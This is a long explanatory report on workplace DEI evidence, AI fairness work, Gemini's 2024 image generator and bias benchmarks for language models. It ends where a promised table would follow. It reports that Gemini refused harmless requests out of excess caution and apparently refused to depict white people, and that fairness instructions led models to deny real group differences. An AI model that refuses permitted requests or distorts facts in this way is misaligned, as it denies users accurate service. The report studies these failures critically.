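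In a draft 2024 letter to the city council, the municipality of Amsterdam described its safeguards against bias by staff. A second person checks every decision on an application, and employees can take a course on working without prejudice. The city reported 301 complaints about how staff treated people from 2021 to 2023, and only four since 2020 whose description mentions discrimination. These numbers are weak evidence of fair treatment, because applicants cannot see whether a caseworker would have sent someone else with the same papers to an investigator. The city promised a separate report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

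## Company diversity programmes and AI fairness teams

Courses on working without prejudice, like the one available to Amsterdam's caseworkers, are the best-known part of DEI programmes. These programmes may also include diversity targets, mentoring, wider recruitment, standard procedures for hiring and promotion, and staff who check that managers follow through. The evidence on these measures varies so much that an overall judgement of DEI would mean little.

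By 1976 more than 60% of big American companies trained their managers to avoid discrimination, according to *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2024). Many later added other measures. Yet *Getting to Diversity*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that a black man's chance of being a manager in corporate America stayed at 6% from 1985 to 2018, and a Latino man's at 7%. Critics can take these figures as a sign that DEI fails. Kalev and Dobbin, who are sociologists, think companies have relied too heavily on the least effective DEI measures.

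### Which programmes changed who became a manager

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. The workplaces reported the race and sex of their staff to the EEOC every year, and the researchers asked employers when they had adopted each diversity programme. They could then compare the race and sex of a workplace's managers before and after it adopted a programme, allowing for its industry, the available labour force and its other programmes.

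The broadest gains came after employers made somebody responsible for results. When a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a black woman rose by 27%, a white woman by 19% and a black man by 12%. With full-time diversity staff, the odds for each of these groups rose by 11% to 14%. Because the starting share was low, black women went only from 1.4% of managers to about 1.8% in the average workplace that set up a committee.

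Training for managers made no clear difference to white women or black men, and the odds for black women fell by 7%. Rating managers on their diversity record helped white women slightly, but the odds for black men fell by 8%.

Kalev and Dobbin later analysed data on more than 800 firms from 1971 to 2015, looking at the main kinds of training separately. The table shows the statistically significant relative changes they reported in each group's share of managers after firms introduced a programme.

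| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on legal compliance | −12% | −14% | −5% |
| Training on cultural inclusion | none reported | none reported | +10% |
| Targeted recruitment | +6% | +10% | +11% |
| Formal mentoring | none reported | +15% | none reported |
| Rotation through different jobs | +5% | +4% | +4% |
| Self-managed teams | +6% | +3% | +3% |

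If black women hold 20 of 1,000 management jobs, a 14% fall leaves them with about 17. The change is small, but it is in the wrong direction for a programme meant to reduce discrimination.

Three-quarters of firms that train managers use the legal approach. Sessions often open with stories of well-known lawsuits, and one California hospital requires managers to answer all nine questions correctly before they can finish its online course. Kalev and Dobbin argue that people resent such pressure. The more successful courses invite managers to attend and teach them to listen to staff and lead mixed teams. *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (2016) also criticises compulsory training, reporting that five years after companies introduced it for managers, the proportion of white women, black men and Hispanics in management had not improved.

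Formal mentoring helps people who lack informal contacts among senior staff. When Sun Microsystems opened a mentoring scheme to everyone, women and people of color signed up in large numbers, while white men more often declined. A scheme open to all avoids much of the objection to racial preferences. In targeted recruitment, managers look for applicants at places such as historically black colleges and women's professional associations. This changes who applies, but the employer can still judge all applicants by the same standard.

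Targets are more contentious. Kalev and colleagues cite Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, which found that goals for hiring white women, black women and black men had positive effects. Almost no employer met its goals, so they did not act as quotas. A target that affects a manager's pay puts more pressure on individual decisions. *The Miscalculation of Corporate DEI Risk* (Fairfax and Martinez, 2026) reports that after 2020, McDonald's, Nike and Starbucks linked senior executives' pay to the representation of women and racial minorities in leadership.

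Standard procedures for hiring and promotion leave less room for favouritism, but they can entrench requirements the job does not need. In the 2006 study, the odds for black men and women were slightly lower in workplaces with more formal personnel policies. Kalev and colleagues suggest such policies may inflate educational requirements.

Firms chose which of these programmes to adopt, so other changes at a firm may explain some of the results. A company that starts a mentoring scheme may also have a new chief executive who promotes different people, although Kalev and Dobbin ran checks for changes of this kind. Their measure of success is also open to dispute, because figures on who holds management jobs cannot show whether a rise in the number of black managers means that a firm has stopped overlooking good candidates or has begun to favour candidates by race.

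### What experiments on training found

Experiments that assign training at random give better evidence of cause and effect. In *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019), a global organisation invited 10,983 employees to take an hour-long online course. The researchers randomly assigned the 3,016 who began it to a course on stereotyping or a similar-looking one on active listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up. The first course explained research on stereotyping, gave employees feedback on their own associations between gender and careers, and let them practise responses to workplace situations.

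Employees who took these lessons expressed about 0.15 standard deviations more support for women at the end. The organisation then ran programmes with no apparent connection to the course. Three weeks after enrolment closed, it asked employees to choose colleagues to mentor over coffee, and the lessons had not changed the overall number of women chosen. Fourteen weeks after enrolment closed, the lessons also made no overall difference to whether employees were more willing to speak by phone with a new female recruit than with a new male one.

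Some groups did act differently. For every five women in the United States assigned to the lessons, about one more woman received an invitation to coffee. American employees also nominated more racial minorities for recognition, with minority employees accounting for most of the increase. Chang and colleagues found no backlash, perhaps because the course was voluntary and the staff already had fairly progressive views on gender. The change in attitudes may be partly superficial, since someone who has just finished a course on bias knows which survey answers look good.

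Most experiments in this field are less informative about workplaces. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. In 76% of them, the treatment was cheap, easy and lasted under ten minutes. A third of the research tested imagined or second-hand contact with another group, and few studies tested the diversity training that employers use.

Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes over failures. A study with 50 people in each group needs a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, whereas one with 1,000 per group needs only about 0.09. If journals publish only significant results, the small studies they print will exaggerate the benefits. Paluck and colleagues found that large, careful experiments in real settings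 often had limited effects.

Some critics say DEI material does harm. The Network Contagion Research Institute, a US research group, reported in 2024 that some DEI texts made readers see hostility where none was shown. If employees reacted the same way, they might wrongly accuse colleagues, and figures on who becomes a manager would not reveal the problem. But reading a text is different from attending a course, and someone's judgement of a described situation does not show how they would treat a colleague. Readers may also guess what answer the researchers expect after a text about discrimination, just as employees may after a course on bias.

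Kalev and Dobbin place more hope in contact between people who work together as equals. During the Second World War, the US Army added black platoons to some white companies. In all-white companies, 62% of white soldiers said they would strongly dislike this, compared with 7% in companies that had done it. Kalev and Dobbin think that mentoring, job rotation and self-managed teams may reduce prejudice in a similar way, but accept that they cannot establish this from their data. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, finds remarkably weak evidence for real-world efforts to reduce prejudice.

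### Equal treatment or equal results

Many critics would oppose DEI programmes even if they worked. Mike Gonzalez of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put this case to a task force of the US House of Representatives in July 2026. *DEI Is a Threat to the Republic* (Gonzalez, 2026) argues that civil rights law requires institutions to treat individuals alike, while DEI measures fairness by equal results for groups. If an institution treats every gap as evidence of injustice, the logical response is to adjust its decisions by race or sex until the gap closes, which means treating people differently because of something they were born with and cannot change.

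Gonzalez also objects to what some programmes teach and reward. New York City seminars for educators listed "objectivity" and "worship of the written word" among the hallmarks of white supremacy. Universities asked job candidates for diversity statements, which Gonzalez believes worked as ideological filters.

The argument for equal treatment is strongest against programmes that reserve places or give extra credit by race, and weaker against mentoring schemes open to everyone. It does not depend on studies of the programmes' results, and Gonzalez cites none. An institution can also look for gaps between groups without using racial preference to close them. Researchers found the hospital algorithm's faulty target by comparing black and white patients, and they could correct it without using anyone's race.

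Some defenders of DEI accept part of the criticism. In *Employers Can Reduce DEI Risk With Narrow But Deep Equality Work* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Kenji Yoshino and David Glasgow of NYU School of Law advise employers to give up demographic preferences and programmes restricted to particular groups. Instead, they advise employers to look for sources of bias in recruitment, performance evaluation, promotion, layoffs and other workplace procedures.

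Yoshino and Glasgow cite a study of professors' ratings. Women did worse than men on a ten-point scale, but a six-point scale almost eliminated the gap. The researchers suggested that a ten implies perfection, which people associate more readily with men. Yoshino and Glasgow add that Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC and strongly opposes DEI, supports steps such as removing unnecessary degree requirements and advertising promotion opportunities.

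Yoshino and Glasgow call this approach legally safe, but the Office of Legal Counsel would object if an employer dropped a degree requirement to hire more black applicants. The approach is also less well tested than its supporters imply, since a better rating scale for professors does not show what would happen if a company revised all its procedures.

### How AI fairness work differs

An AI fairness team works on a company's products rather than its staffing, which is the job of a DEI department. The team may run audits that compare errors or outputs across groups, and write documentation for buyers on what data a model was trained on and where it performs badly. It can recommend changes or a delay when it reviews a product before launch. Companies can also ask outsiders to test a product for problems that their own staff have missed.

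Google reported in published research that its image generator tended to favour men and lighter-skinned faces when asked to depict people in various professions. The company also adopted Ellis Monk's skin tone scale. These efforts did not prevent the failed launch of Gemini's image generator, whose safeguards against stereotypes led it to produce inaccurate historical pictures.

In the Associated Press article *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), Matt O'Brien calls efforts to reduce AI bias the companies' "DEI work in AI products". Company diversity programmes and AI fairness work share some aims, but a technology company also has a commercial reason to make its products work for everyone. Google wants customers in India, China and Africa, and Monk describes that part of the work as "kind of DEI-immune".

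Evidence about workplace training does not show whether testing a model reduces its bias. A course may fail because managers resent it or return to their old routines, and neither explanation applies to a model. Developers can also measure the effect of a change more easily. They can give a hiring model 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, change the model, and run the same pairs again. No company can repeat a year of promotions with and without a mentoring scheme, and Kalev and Dobbin say that chief diversity officers rarely know whether their programmes work. However, a model may appear balanced in tests on old cases but not on new ones, as Amsterdam found after reweighting its model.

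The results for diversity committees are a closer comparison for AI fairness teams. A fairness team that cannot delay a launch may achieve little, just as a diversity course may achieve little if nobody is responsible for following it up. But Kalev and colleagues measured who became a manager, so their findings cannot show that a similar committee would improve an AI model.

The moral argument about equal treatment carries over more directly. Someone who opposes racial preferences in hiring has the same reason to oppose a screening program with a lower cutoff score for one race. That reason does not apply to adjusting a camera so that it exposes darker faces properly.

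### Letters from Congress and new wording at NIST

By early 2025 the political dispute over DEI had reached AI companies. On 13 March Representative Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 of them, including Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Associated Press called these requests subpoenas, but the committee's record, *Letters*, lists them as requests for information and uses "subpoena" only for other demands.

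The requests concerned past efforts to promote equity and reduce bias in AI. According to the Associated Press, Jordan wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" companies to censor lawful speech. Evidence of coercion would be serious, but it would not show that testing a model for bias was a mistake, since companies can do that without government pressure. The committee subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025, but that demand concerned foreign governments' rules on speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

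The administration objected to more than censorship. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Biden's AI policies promoted "social divisions and redistribution in the name of equity". Asked for examples, the administration quoted a research strategy's warning that AI systems without proper controls could worsen inequitable outcomes. This warning is weak support for the charge because it describes a risk and does not call for redistribution.

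NIST also changed the agreement for scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired report, says the new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) says the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in models' outputs, and criticises the change as short-sighted.

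Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, replied that anyone worried about ideological bias in AI already accepts that algorithms can be biased. But ideological and demographic bias can require different tests. A researcher who checked only for political slant would miss discrimination by a model that describes both political parties fairly but ranks job applicants differently by race.

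The practical effect of the new wording is uncertain. NIST continued to publish demographic results for face recognition, including in its December 2025 guide. In 2026 it renamed the consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that it had set up alongside the institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium's six task groups include one on the bias and limitations of generative tools and another on documentation cards. NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to judge how much work on discrimination continued.

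### What companies have cut and kept

Many companies have retreated from DEI. The legal scholars Fairfax and Martinez describe firms that quietly abandoned programmes or removed references to equity from their governance documents. The Justice Department had begun to investigate diversity practices at government contractors under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Fairfax and Martinez argue that company boards failed to weigh risks properly both when they rushed into DEI after 2020 and when they rushed out of it. Dropping a programme may reduce a legal risk but create other risks, such as damage to the company's reputation or its relations with staff.

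A company that closes a DEI programme may still test its products for bias. Google and other companies have built Monk's scale into dozens of products, including phone cameras and video games. Monk does not think the scale is under threat, but is more concerned about funding for new projects. President Trump has cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants that touched on DEI, although the Associated Press describes the administration's influence on commercial AI as more indirect.

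Companies also face commercial pressure to do less. The success of ChatGPT after 2022 pushed companies such as Google to be less cautious in order to catch up, and Monk expects funding for inclusive technology to suffer when companies rush to release new products.

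## Google Gemini's image generator

In early February 2024 Google began letting users of its Gemini chatbot create images of people. It turned the feature off about three weeks later, after Gemini drew black Vikings and Nazi soldiers of several races. Google had been trying to correct a fault in earlier image generators, which often exaggerated stereotypes about who does which job.

### The stereotypes in earlier generators

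An image generator learns from captioned pictures, mostly from the internet, and tends to draw whatever usually accompanies a word. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Federico Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, for faces of people in ten occupations. They found that the model exaggerated the sex and race imbalances in US labour statistics. Every flight attendant it drew looked female, although women hold only a slight majority of those jobs, according to *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024).

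In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, three of them from before 2024, and found that the images overrepresented men in most occupations. Women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the images, compared with 48% in the US workforce. In one version they were 17% of teachers (74% in the workforce), and in another 31% of hair stylists (92% in the workforce).

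The errors by race ran in more than one direction. Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi report in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) that images of nurses, housekeepers, childcare workers and announcers underrepresented white people by more than 50% compared with labour statistics.

Safety measures caused some of the bias. OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2, and *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this filtering created or amplified demographic biases. Sexual pictures disproportionately show women, so filtering them out removes a larger share of the pictures of women than of men. If a collection has 500 pictures of each sex and the filter removes 5% of the men and 25% of the women, men make up 56% of what remains. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that making the broad filters less selective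 reduced the bias against images of women in DALL-E 3.

In 2022 OpenAI also changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". A new technique made the images reflect "the diversity of the world's population", according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. In the company's internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, which could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked or how it treated requests for historical scenes.

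### What Gemini drew and what it refused

Google tried a similar remedy two years later. Besides the Vikings and Nazi soldiers, Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* says the pictures often downplayed or ignored white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the image generator's errors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

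Raghavan defended the original aim, saying that Gemini has users all over the world and that someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But he said that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to generate images of any group.

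The post confirms that Google tuned for variety and failed to make exceptions, but it doesn't explain how Google did the tuning. A common outside explanation is prompt rewriting, in which software adds words to a user's request before the image model receives it. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) links errors of this kind to added instructions about diversity. Google could also have trained the image model itself to vary the people it draws, which might have led to the same pictures. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cautions that neither a bad image nor a chatbot's explanation is enough to establish the cause.

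### How prompt rewriting can go wrong

Suppose a user asks an imaginary product for four pictures of "a doctor with a patient". A rewriting system could handle the request like this:

1. The product passes the request to a language model, with a standing instruction from the developer to add varied ethnicities whenever a request for people does not mention any.
2. The language model finds no ethnicity in the request, so it writes four new prompts, for a white, a black, an East Asian and a South Asian doctor.
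3. The image model receives the new prompts and draws one picture from each. It never receives the original request.
4. The user sees the four pictures, but may not see the prompts behind them.

All four pictures are plausible, because doctors come from all four groups. The same rule gives different results for other requests:

| Request | What the rule adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor with a patient | Four ethnicities | Four plausible pictures |
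| A white veterinarian with a dog | Nothing, because the user gave an ethnicity | Four correct pictures |
| Vikings landing in England | Four ethnicities | One plausible picture and three false ones |

The word "Vikings" already implies roughly what the people should look like, but the rule accounts only for explicit mentions of ethnicity. Choosing one of the four groups independently at random for each picture would not help, because all four pictures would show white Vikings only once in 256 attempts on average.

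An exception for historical requests would not be enough, because the date of a scene doesn't determine whether it could include a diverse group of people. A picture of sailors in 1800 could show people from many countries, while a picture of the current Japanese cabinet could not. The system therefore has to judge each request individually. Wang and colleagues call this ability "difference awareness" in text models.

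### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Wan and colleagues built a test called DoFaiR from 756 combinations of a historical event and a group of participants, 600 about race and 156 about gender. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia passages to label who took part. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". A program then sorted the faces into seven racial categories and two genders. One score counts how many categories a picture correctly includes or leaves out. A picture that wrongly adds one racial group and omits another gets five of the seven right.

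The table gives this score for DALL-E 3. Ranges cover two different diversity phrases.

| Prompt | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Diversity phrase | 56.4–56.6% | 69.7–71.7% |
| Diversity phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9–64.8% | 70.0–71.8% |
| Diversity phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 77.5–79.3% |

The diversity phrases reduced accuracy, but DALL-E 3 also made many mistakes without them. Pictures made without the phrases contained on average 1.3 more racial groups than the real event, and those made with them contained 2.0 to 2.2 more. *Synthetic History* (2025) also found implausible mixes of race and gender in 30,000 images of past eras from three other generators. It measured plausibility against a language model's estimates, which may be wrong.

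In the third row of the table, a language model reasoned about the request before DALL-E 3 generated the image. This recovered most of the loss for race but little of the loss for gender. The language model sometimes correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, but still planned how to add women because the prompt included a request for diversity.

Looking up the facts worked better. The system searched Wikipedia for the people involved, and a language model added the results to the prompt. Accuracy for race rose above its original level, and accuracy for gender returned to roughly its original level. But the test favours this method, because the researchers had used the same kind of Wikipedia search to write the correct answers. The method might do worse on events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

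Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, proved that accuracy and an even spread of answers must sometimes conflict. Suppose each question has *k* possible groups as answers and only one is correct. If a model answers correctly with frequency *a*, its evenness, where 1 means equal shares for all groups, can be at most

−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k.

With four groups, a model that is right 70% of the time has an evenness of at most 0.68. A model that is always right has an evenness of zero, because it always gives the same answer to the same question.

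This limit applies only to questions with one correct group. No single ethnicity is correct for "a doctor", so a generator can show varied doctors without losing accuracy about Vikings. Huang and colleagues also test accuracy by asking for a portrait of someone who represents, for example, the highest unemployment rate. This test is doubtful because unemployed people come from every group.

Developers can also set the mix of people by fine-tuning the model. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) covers this method, among others, in its review of earlier work. Suppose a developer wants women to make up half of all doctors. The model draws 40 doctors, a classifier counts 30 men, and training adjusts the model so that about ten of those pictures would show women instead. After enough rounds, the model produces the chosen mix without any words added to the prompt. Raza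 and colleagues warn that badly specified controls can lower image quality or overshoot the target. The developer must also make sure that a mix meant for doctors does not affect pictures of other groups, such as Vikings.

### How newer generators behave

Google's later models do not show the bias that people complained about in 2024. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) gave Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and collected 1,600 images from each model.

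| Share of images | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Small changes in wording had large effects on OpenAI's model. The prompt "a human being" produced 99% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women. The figures for race may be too extreme, because the program that assigned the labels classified nearly everyone in Gemini's images as white even though their skin tones varied considerably. Balestrio tested the versions that Google and OpenAI provide to software developers. A consumer app built on the same model could add its own step that rewrites prompts and give different results.

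Other audits found similar problems. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared the people shown by eight Western and Chinese image generators with the world's population. Only two generators had a fairly even balance of men and women, and all eight were far from the world's racial mix. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, generating 100 images for each prompt. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people, relative to US census data, more than the other two models did.

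Google did better on gender. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 image generators on 75 job descriptions. Google's Imagen 4 drew 52% men and Imagen 4 Fast drew 57%, compared with 73% for the most skewed model. Contreras works for the company that makes the test, and each model drew only one picture per job.

The generators showed too many men in all three categories of jobs, which fits a general bias toward men better than Contreras's conclusion that they amplify stereotypes. Men appeared in 93% of the images for typically male jobs, compared with their average share of 81% of those jobs in the United States. The corresponding figures were 68% and 50% for mixed jobs, and 22.5% and 17% for typically female jobs.

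Users can still cause overcorrection by asking for diversity. Raza and colleagues asked Imagen 4 for pictures of chief executives and got only white people. When they added an instruction to show diversity, 89% of the executives were Asian, 11% were black and none were white. With Grok-2, the same kind of instruction changed the executives from all men to all women. Each result comes from only ten pictures, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

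### Which mix of people is right?

If a user asks for "a nurse" without other details, a developer could aim for images that match the mix found among real nurses. In the US statistics that Gupta and Brown use, 87% of nurses are women. Supporters of this target can say it describes the world as it is. Opponents can say it repeats the results of past discrimination, and that a child who sees almost only female nurses may conclude that men cannot do the job.

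Even matching real demographics requires judgement. Women make up 48% of American scientists, but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists, so the correct share for "a scientist" depends on what kind of scientist the user has in mind. A user may also want only one picture, which can't reflect the statistics for a whole group. If the model drew the most likely person every time, all its nurses would be women. To match the real share, it would have to draw a man in about one of every eight requests.

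Showing groups in equal shares avoids the need for labour statistics, but would make the proportion of male nurses far higher than it is in reality. For race, equal shares also depend on how the developer divides people into groups. If white, black, Hispanic and Asian people each make up 25% of the pictures, splitting "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian would give each of the five groups 20%, raising the total Asian share to 40%.

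OpenAI chose the world's population as the demographic target for DALL-E 2. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, so this target would make more than a third of firefighters look Indian or Chinese, even for a user in Norway or Nigeria. Using the population of the user's country would produce more familiar pictures, but a Norwegian teacher preparing a lesson on Nigeria would get mostly Norwegian-looking people unless the teacher mentioned Nigeria.

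The easiest case is when users say what they want, and Raghavan accepts that Gemini should follow such requests. Choosing what to show is harder when the user hasn't specified and the facts do not settle the matter. A developer could publish its default and let users change it, which would also answer part of the complaint that companies make such choices in secret. Mucher and colleagues leave the choice of target to the institutions that use a generator, and report only how far each model departs from census figures.

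The usual objection to racial preferences is weaker in image generation than in hiring, because a picture of a black doctor does not take a job from a white doctor. The objection still applies if a generator refuses to draw one group, because users who ask for that group get a worse service. Separately, Mucher and colleagues argue that a US public body could violate the constitutional protection of free speech if it required AI companies to meet demographic targets.

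### Ideology or a badly specified rule

Critics of Google blamed the 2024 pictures on a "pro-diversity bias" in the company's culture, while others saw a well-meant but imperfect attempt to show variety, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. The critics' view later influenced federal policy on AI. The two views overlap because Google openly wanted variety, which was a value judgement. They differ over whether Google knowingly put variety ahead of accuracy or failed to foresee its rule's effects.

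Matched requests could have helped show whether Gemini's rule was badly specified or meant to reduce the number of white people. A badly specified rule would add white and Asian people to a picture of Zulu warriors as readily as it added black people to a picture of Vikings, while a rule meant to reduce the number of white people would change only the picture of Vikings. Similarly, if Gemini were generally cautious, it would refuse requests for "a white couple" and "a black couple" about equally often. If it refused only the first, Raghavan's explanation would be incomplete.

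Wan and colleagues could not include Gemini in their tests because Google had already stopped it from generating images of people. The examples that users saved are a poor substitute, since people share striking failures and rarely post accurate images. One piece of indirect evidence supports the badly specified rule as the explanation. Gemini's text model suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white actor, for the role of the last emperor of China. But that was a different task, and the text model may have had different instructions.

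Google's own records would be better evidence. Its instructions to Gemini would show whether Google told the model to treat white people differently from others. Pre-launch test results would show whether staff had noticed the historically inaccurate pictures, and messages between managers might show why they launched the feature anyway. The House Judiciary Committee's 2025 request to Google's parent company for material on past efforts to reduce bias could have covered such records.

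## Tests of bias in language models

Developers often check a language model for bias by giving it questions with fixed right answers. By 2024 some leading models made almost no mistakes on the best-known tests. Researchers have since found that some models that pass these tests do not recognise real differences between groups, and some still judge people by stereotypes when nobody has mentioned a group.

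### How a typical test works

Suppose a test gives a language model this question: "A 74-year-old and a 23-year-old were waiting at the bank's help desk. Who was struggling with the banking app?" The model can choose either person or "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown", because the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model that picks the 74-year-old is relying on a stereotype about older people.

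This question follows the format that Parrish, Chen and colleagues introduced in *BBQ* (2021), short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. They wrote 325 templates, which produce 58,492 questions about nine characteristics, including age, race, religion and disability. Some versions add the missing information, such as "The 74-year-old was showing the 23-year-old how to log in", which makes the 23-year-old the right answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) notes that without these versions, a model that always answered "unknown" would appear unbiased. Other versions reverse the question to "Who was good with the app?", to show whether a model names older people whatever the question.

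Researchers usually report accuracy along with a bias score. For questions with too little information, *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the score as

bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1),

where r is the share of answers other than "unknown" that fit the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 questions and follows the stereotype in 80 of the other 100, its score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6. A negative score means that the model leans against stereotypes.

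When a question gave too little information to answer, the models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021 often guessed, and their guesses often fitted stereotypes. Even when the text contained the answer, accuracy was up to 3.4 percentage points higher if that answer matched a stereotype. Later models did much better. Bai, Wang and colleagues found in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly declined to guess in 98% of the BBQ questions with too little information.

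Replacing the two ages in the bank example with "customer A" and "customer B" would not change any of the right answers, so a model that ignored group membership everywhere could score perfectly. Ignoring it is correct for this task. Parrish and colleagues accept that some stereotypes reflect real averages, such as poorer hearing among older people, but an average does not show which of two people misheard. The same model would be wrong to ignore group membership when asked whether hearing loss is more common among older people, or when predicting bowel cancer from incomplete family histories, and BBQ would not detect this fault.

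### Testing whether a model recognises differences

Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 questions to measure difference awareness. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts or law. They cover religion by country, the demographic make-up of occupations, legal exceptions to discrimination rules, and grounds for asylum. One question is whether a synagogue may consider religion when it hires an executive director. The other four sets are normative and concern which assumptions about people are more harmful, which phrases are more offensive, which groups deserve extra help to enter an occupation, and who should avoid wearing certain items, such as a Native American war bonnet at a costume party.

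In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. In the other half, it treats them alike. The researchers calculate two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that require a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was right)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of zero. One that always distinguishes between groups could have a difference awareness of 1, but its contextual awareness would be at most 0.5. Random guessing scores about one third on both.

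In late 2024 the researchers tested ten models from five families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. On BBQ and DiscrimEval, GPT-4o scored between 0.97 and 0.99 and Google's Gemma-2 9b between 0.95 and 1. On the new questions, they rarely scored above 0.75. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers also gave three of the larger models four instructions to be fair, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation might now answer that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged the models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the normative questions, but the models also made more distinctions where they should have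 treated groups alike.

Post-training does not seem to be the whole cause of these failures. In the five cases where the researchers could compare a model with its base model, the post-trained version generally did better on both measures.

Wang and colleagues say that difference awareness addresses the criticisms that fairness work has gone too far and that it has not gone far enough. The descriptive questions answer much of the first criticism, since a model loses marks for denying a fact to seem fair. The normative questions are unlikely to satisfy the same critics. In the set on affirmative action, the answer marked correct is often that Black Americans should get extra help to enter an occupation. Someone who thinks employers should never favour a racial group would choose "neither group" every time and get a difference awareness of zero. The researchers also left out questions about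 extra help for groups that are not marginalised. They advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and not to average the scores.

The affirmative action questions have a technical weakness too. Every occupation in which a group should get help pays more than 1.25 times the median wage, and the rest all pay less than 0.85 times. A model could score well by favouring minorities for well-paid jobs, without knowing who works in them.

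### Missing ability or an easy rule?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues offered a different explanation for the low scores in an October 2026 reply, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but often replace a hard question with an easier one. To decide whether a group should get extra help, a model has to work out whether the groups differ in a relevant way and then what follows from that. A model can skip both steps by applying a rule of equal treatment. The researchers call this heuristic substitution, after a similar idea in the psychology of human judgement.

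They tested it by separating the steps. The model first read short definitions of two principles, equal liberty and the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, and decided which one applied. It then answered the original question. The researchers compared this with direct answers from ten models on the four normative sets. The table shows the averages across the models.

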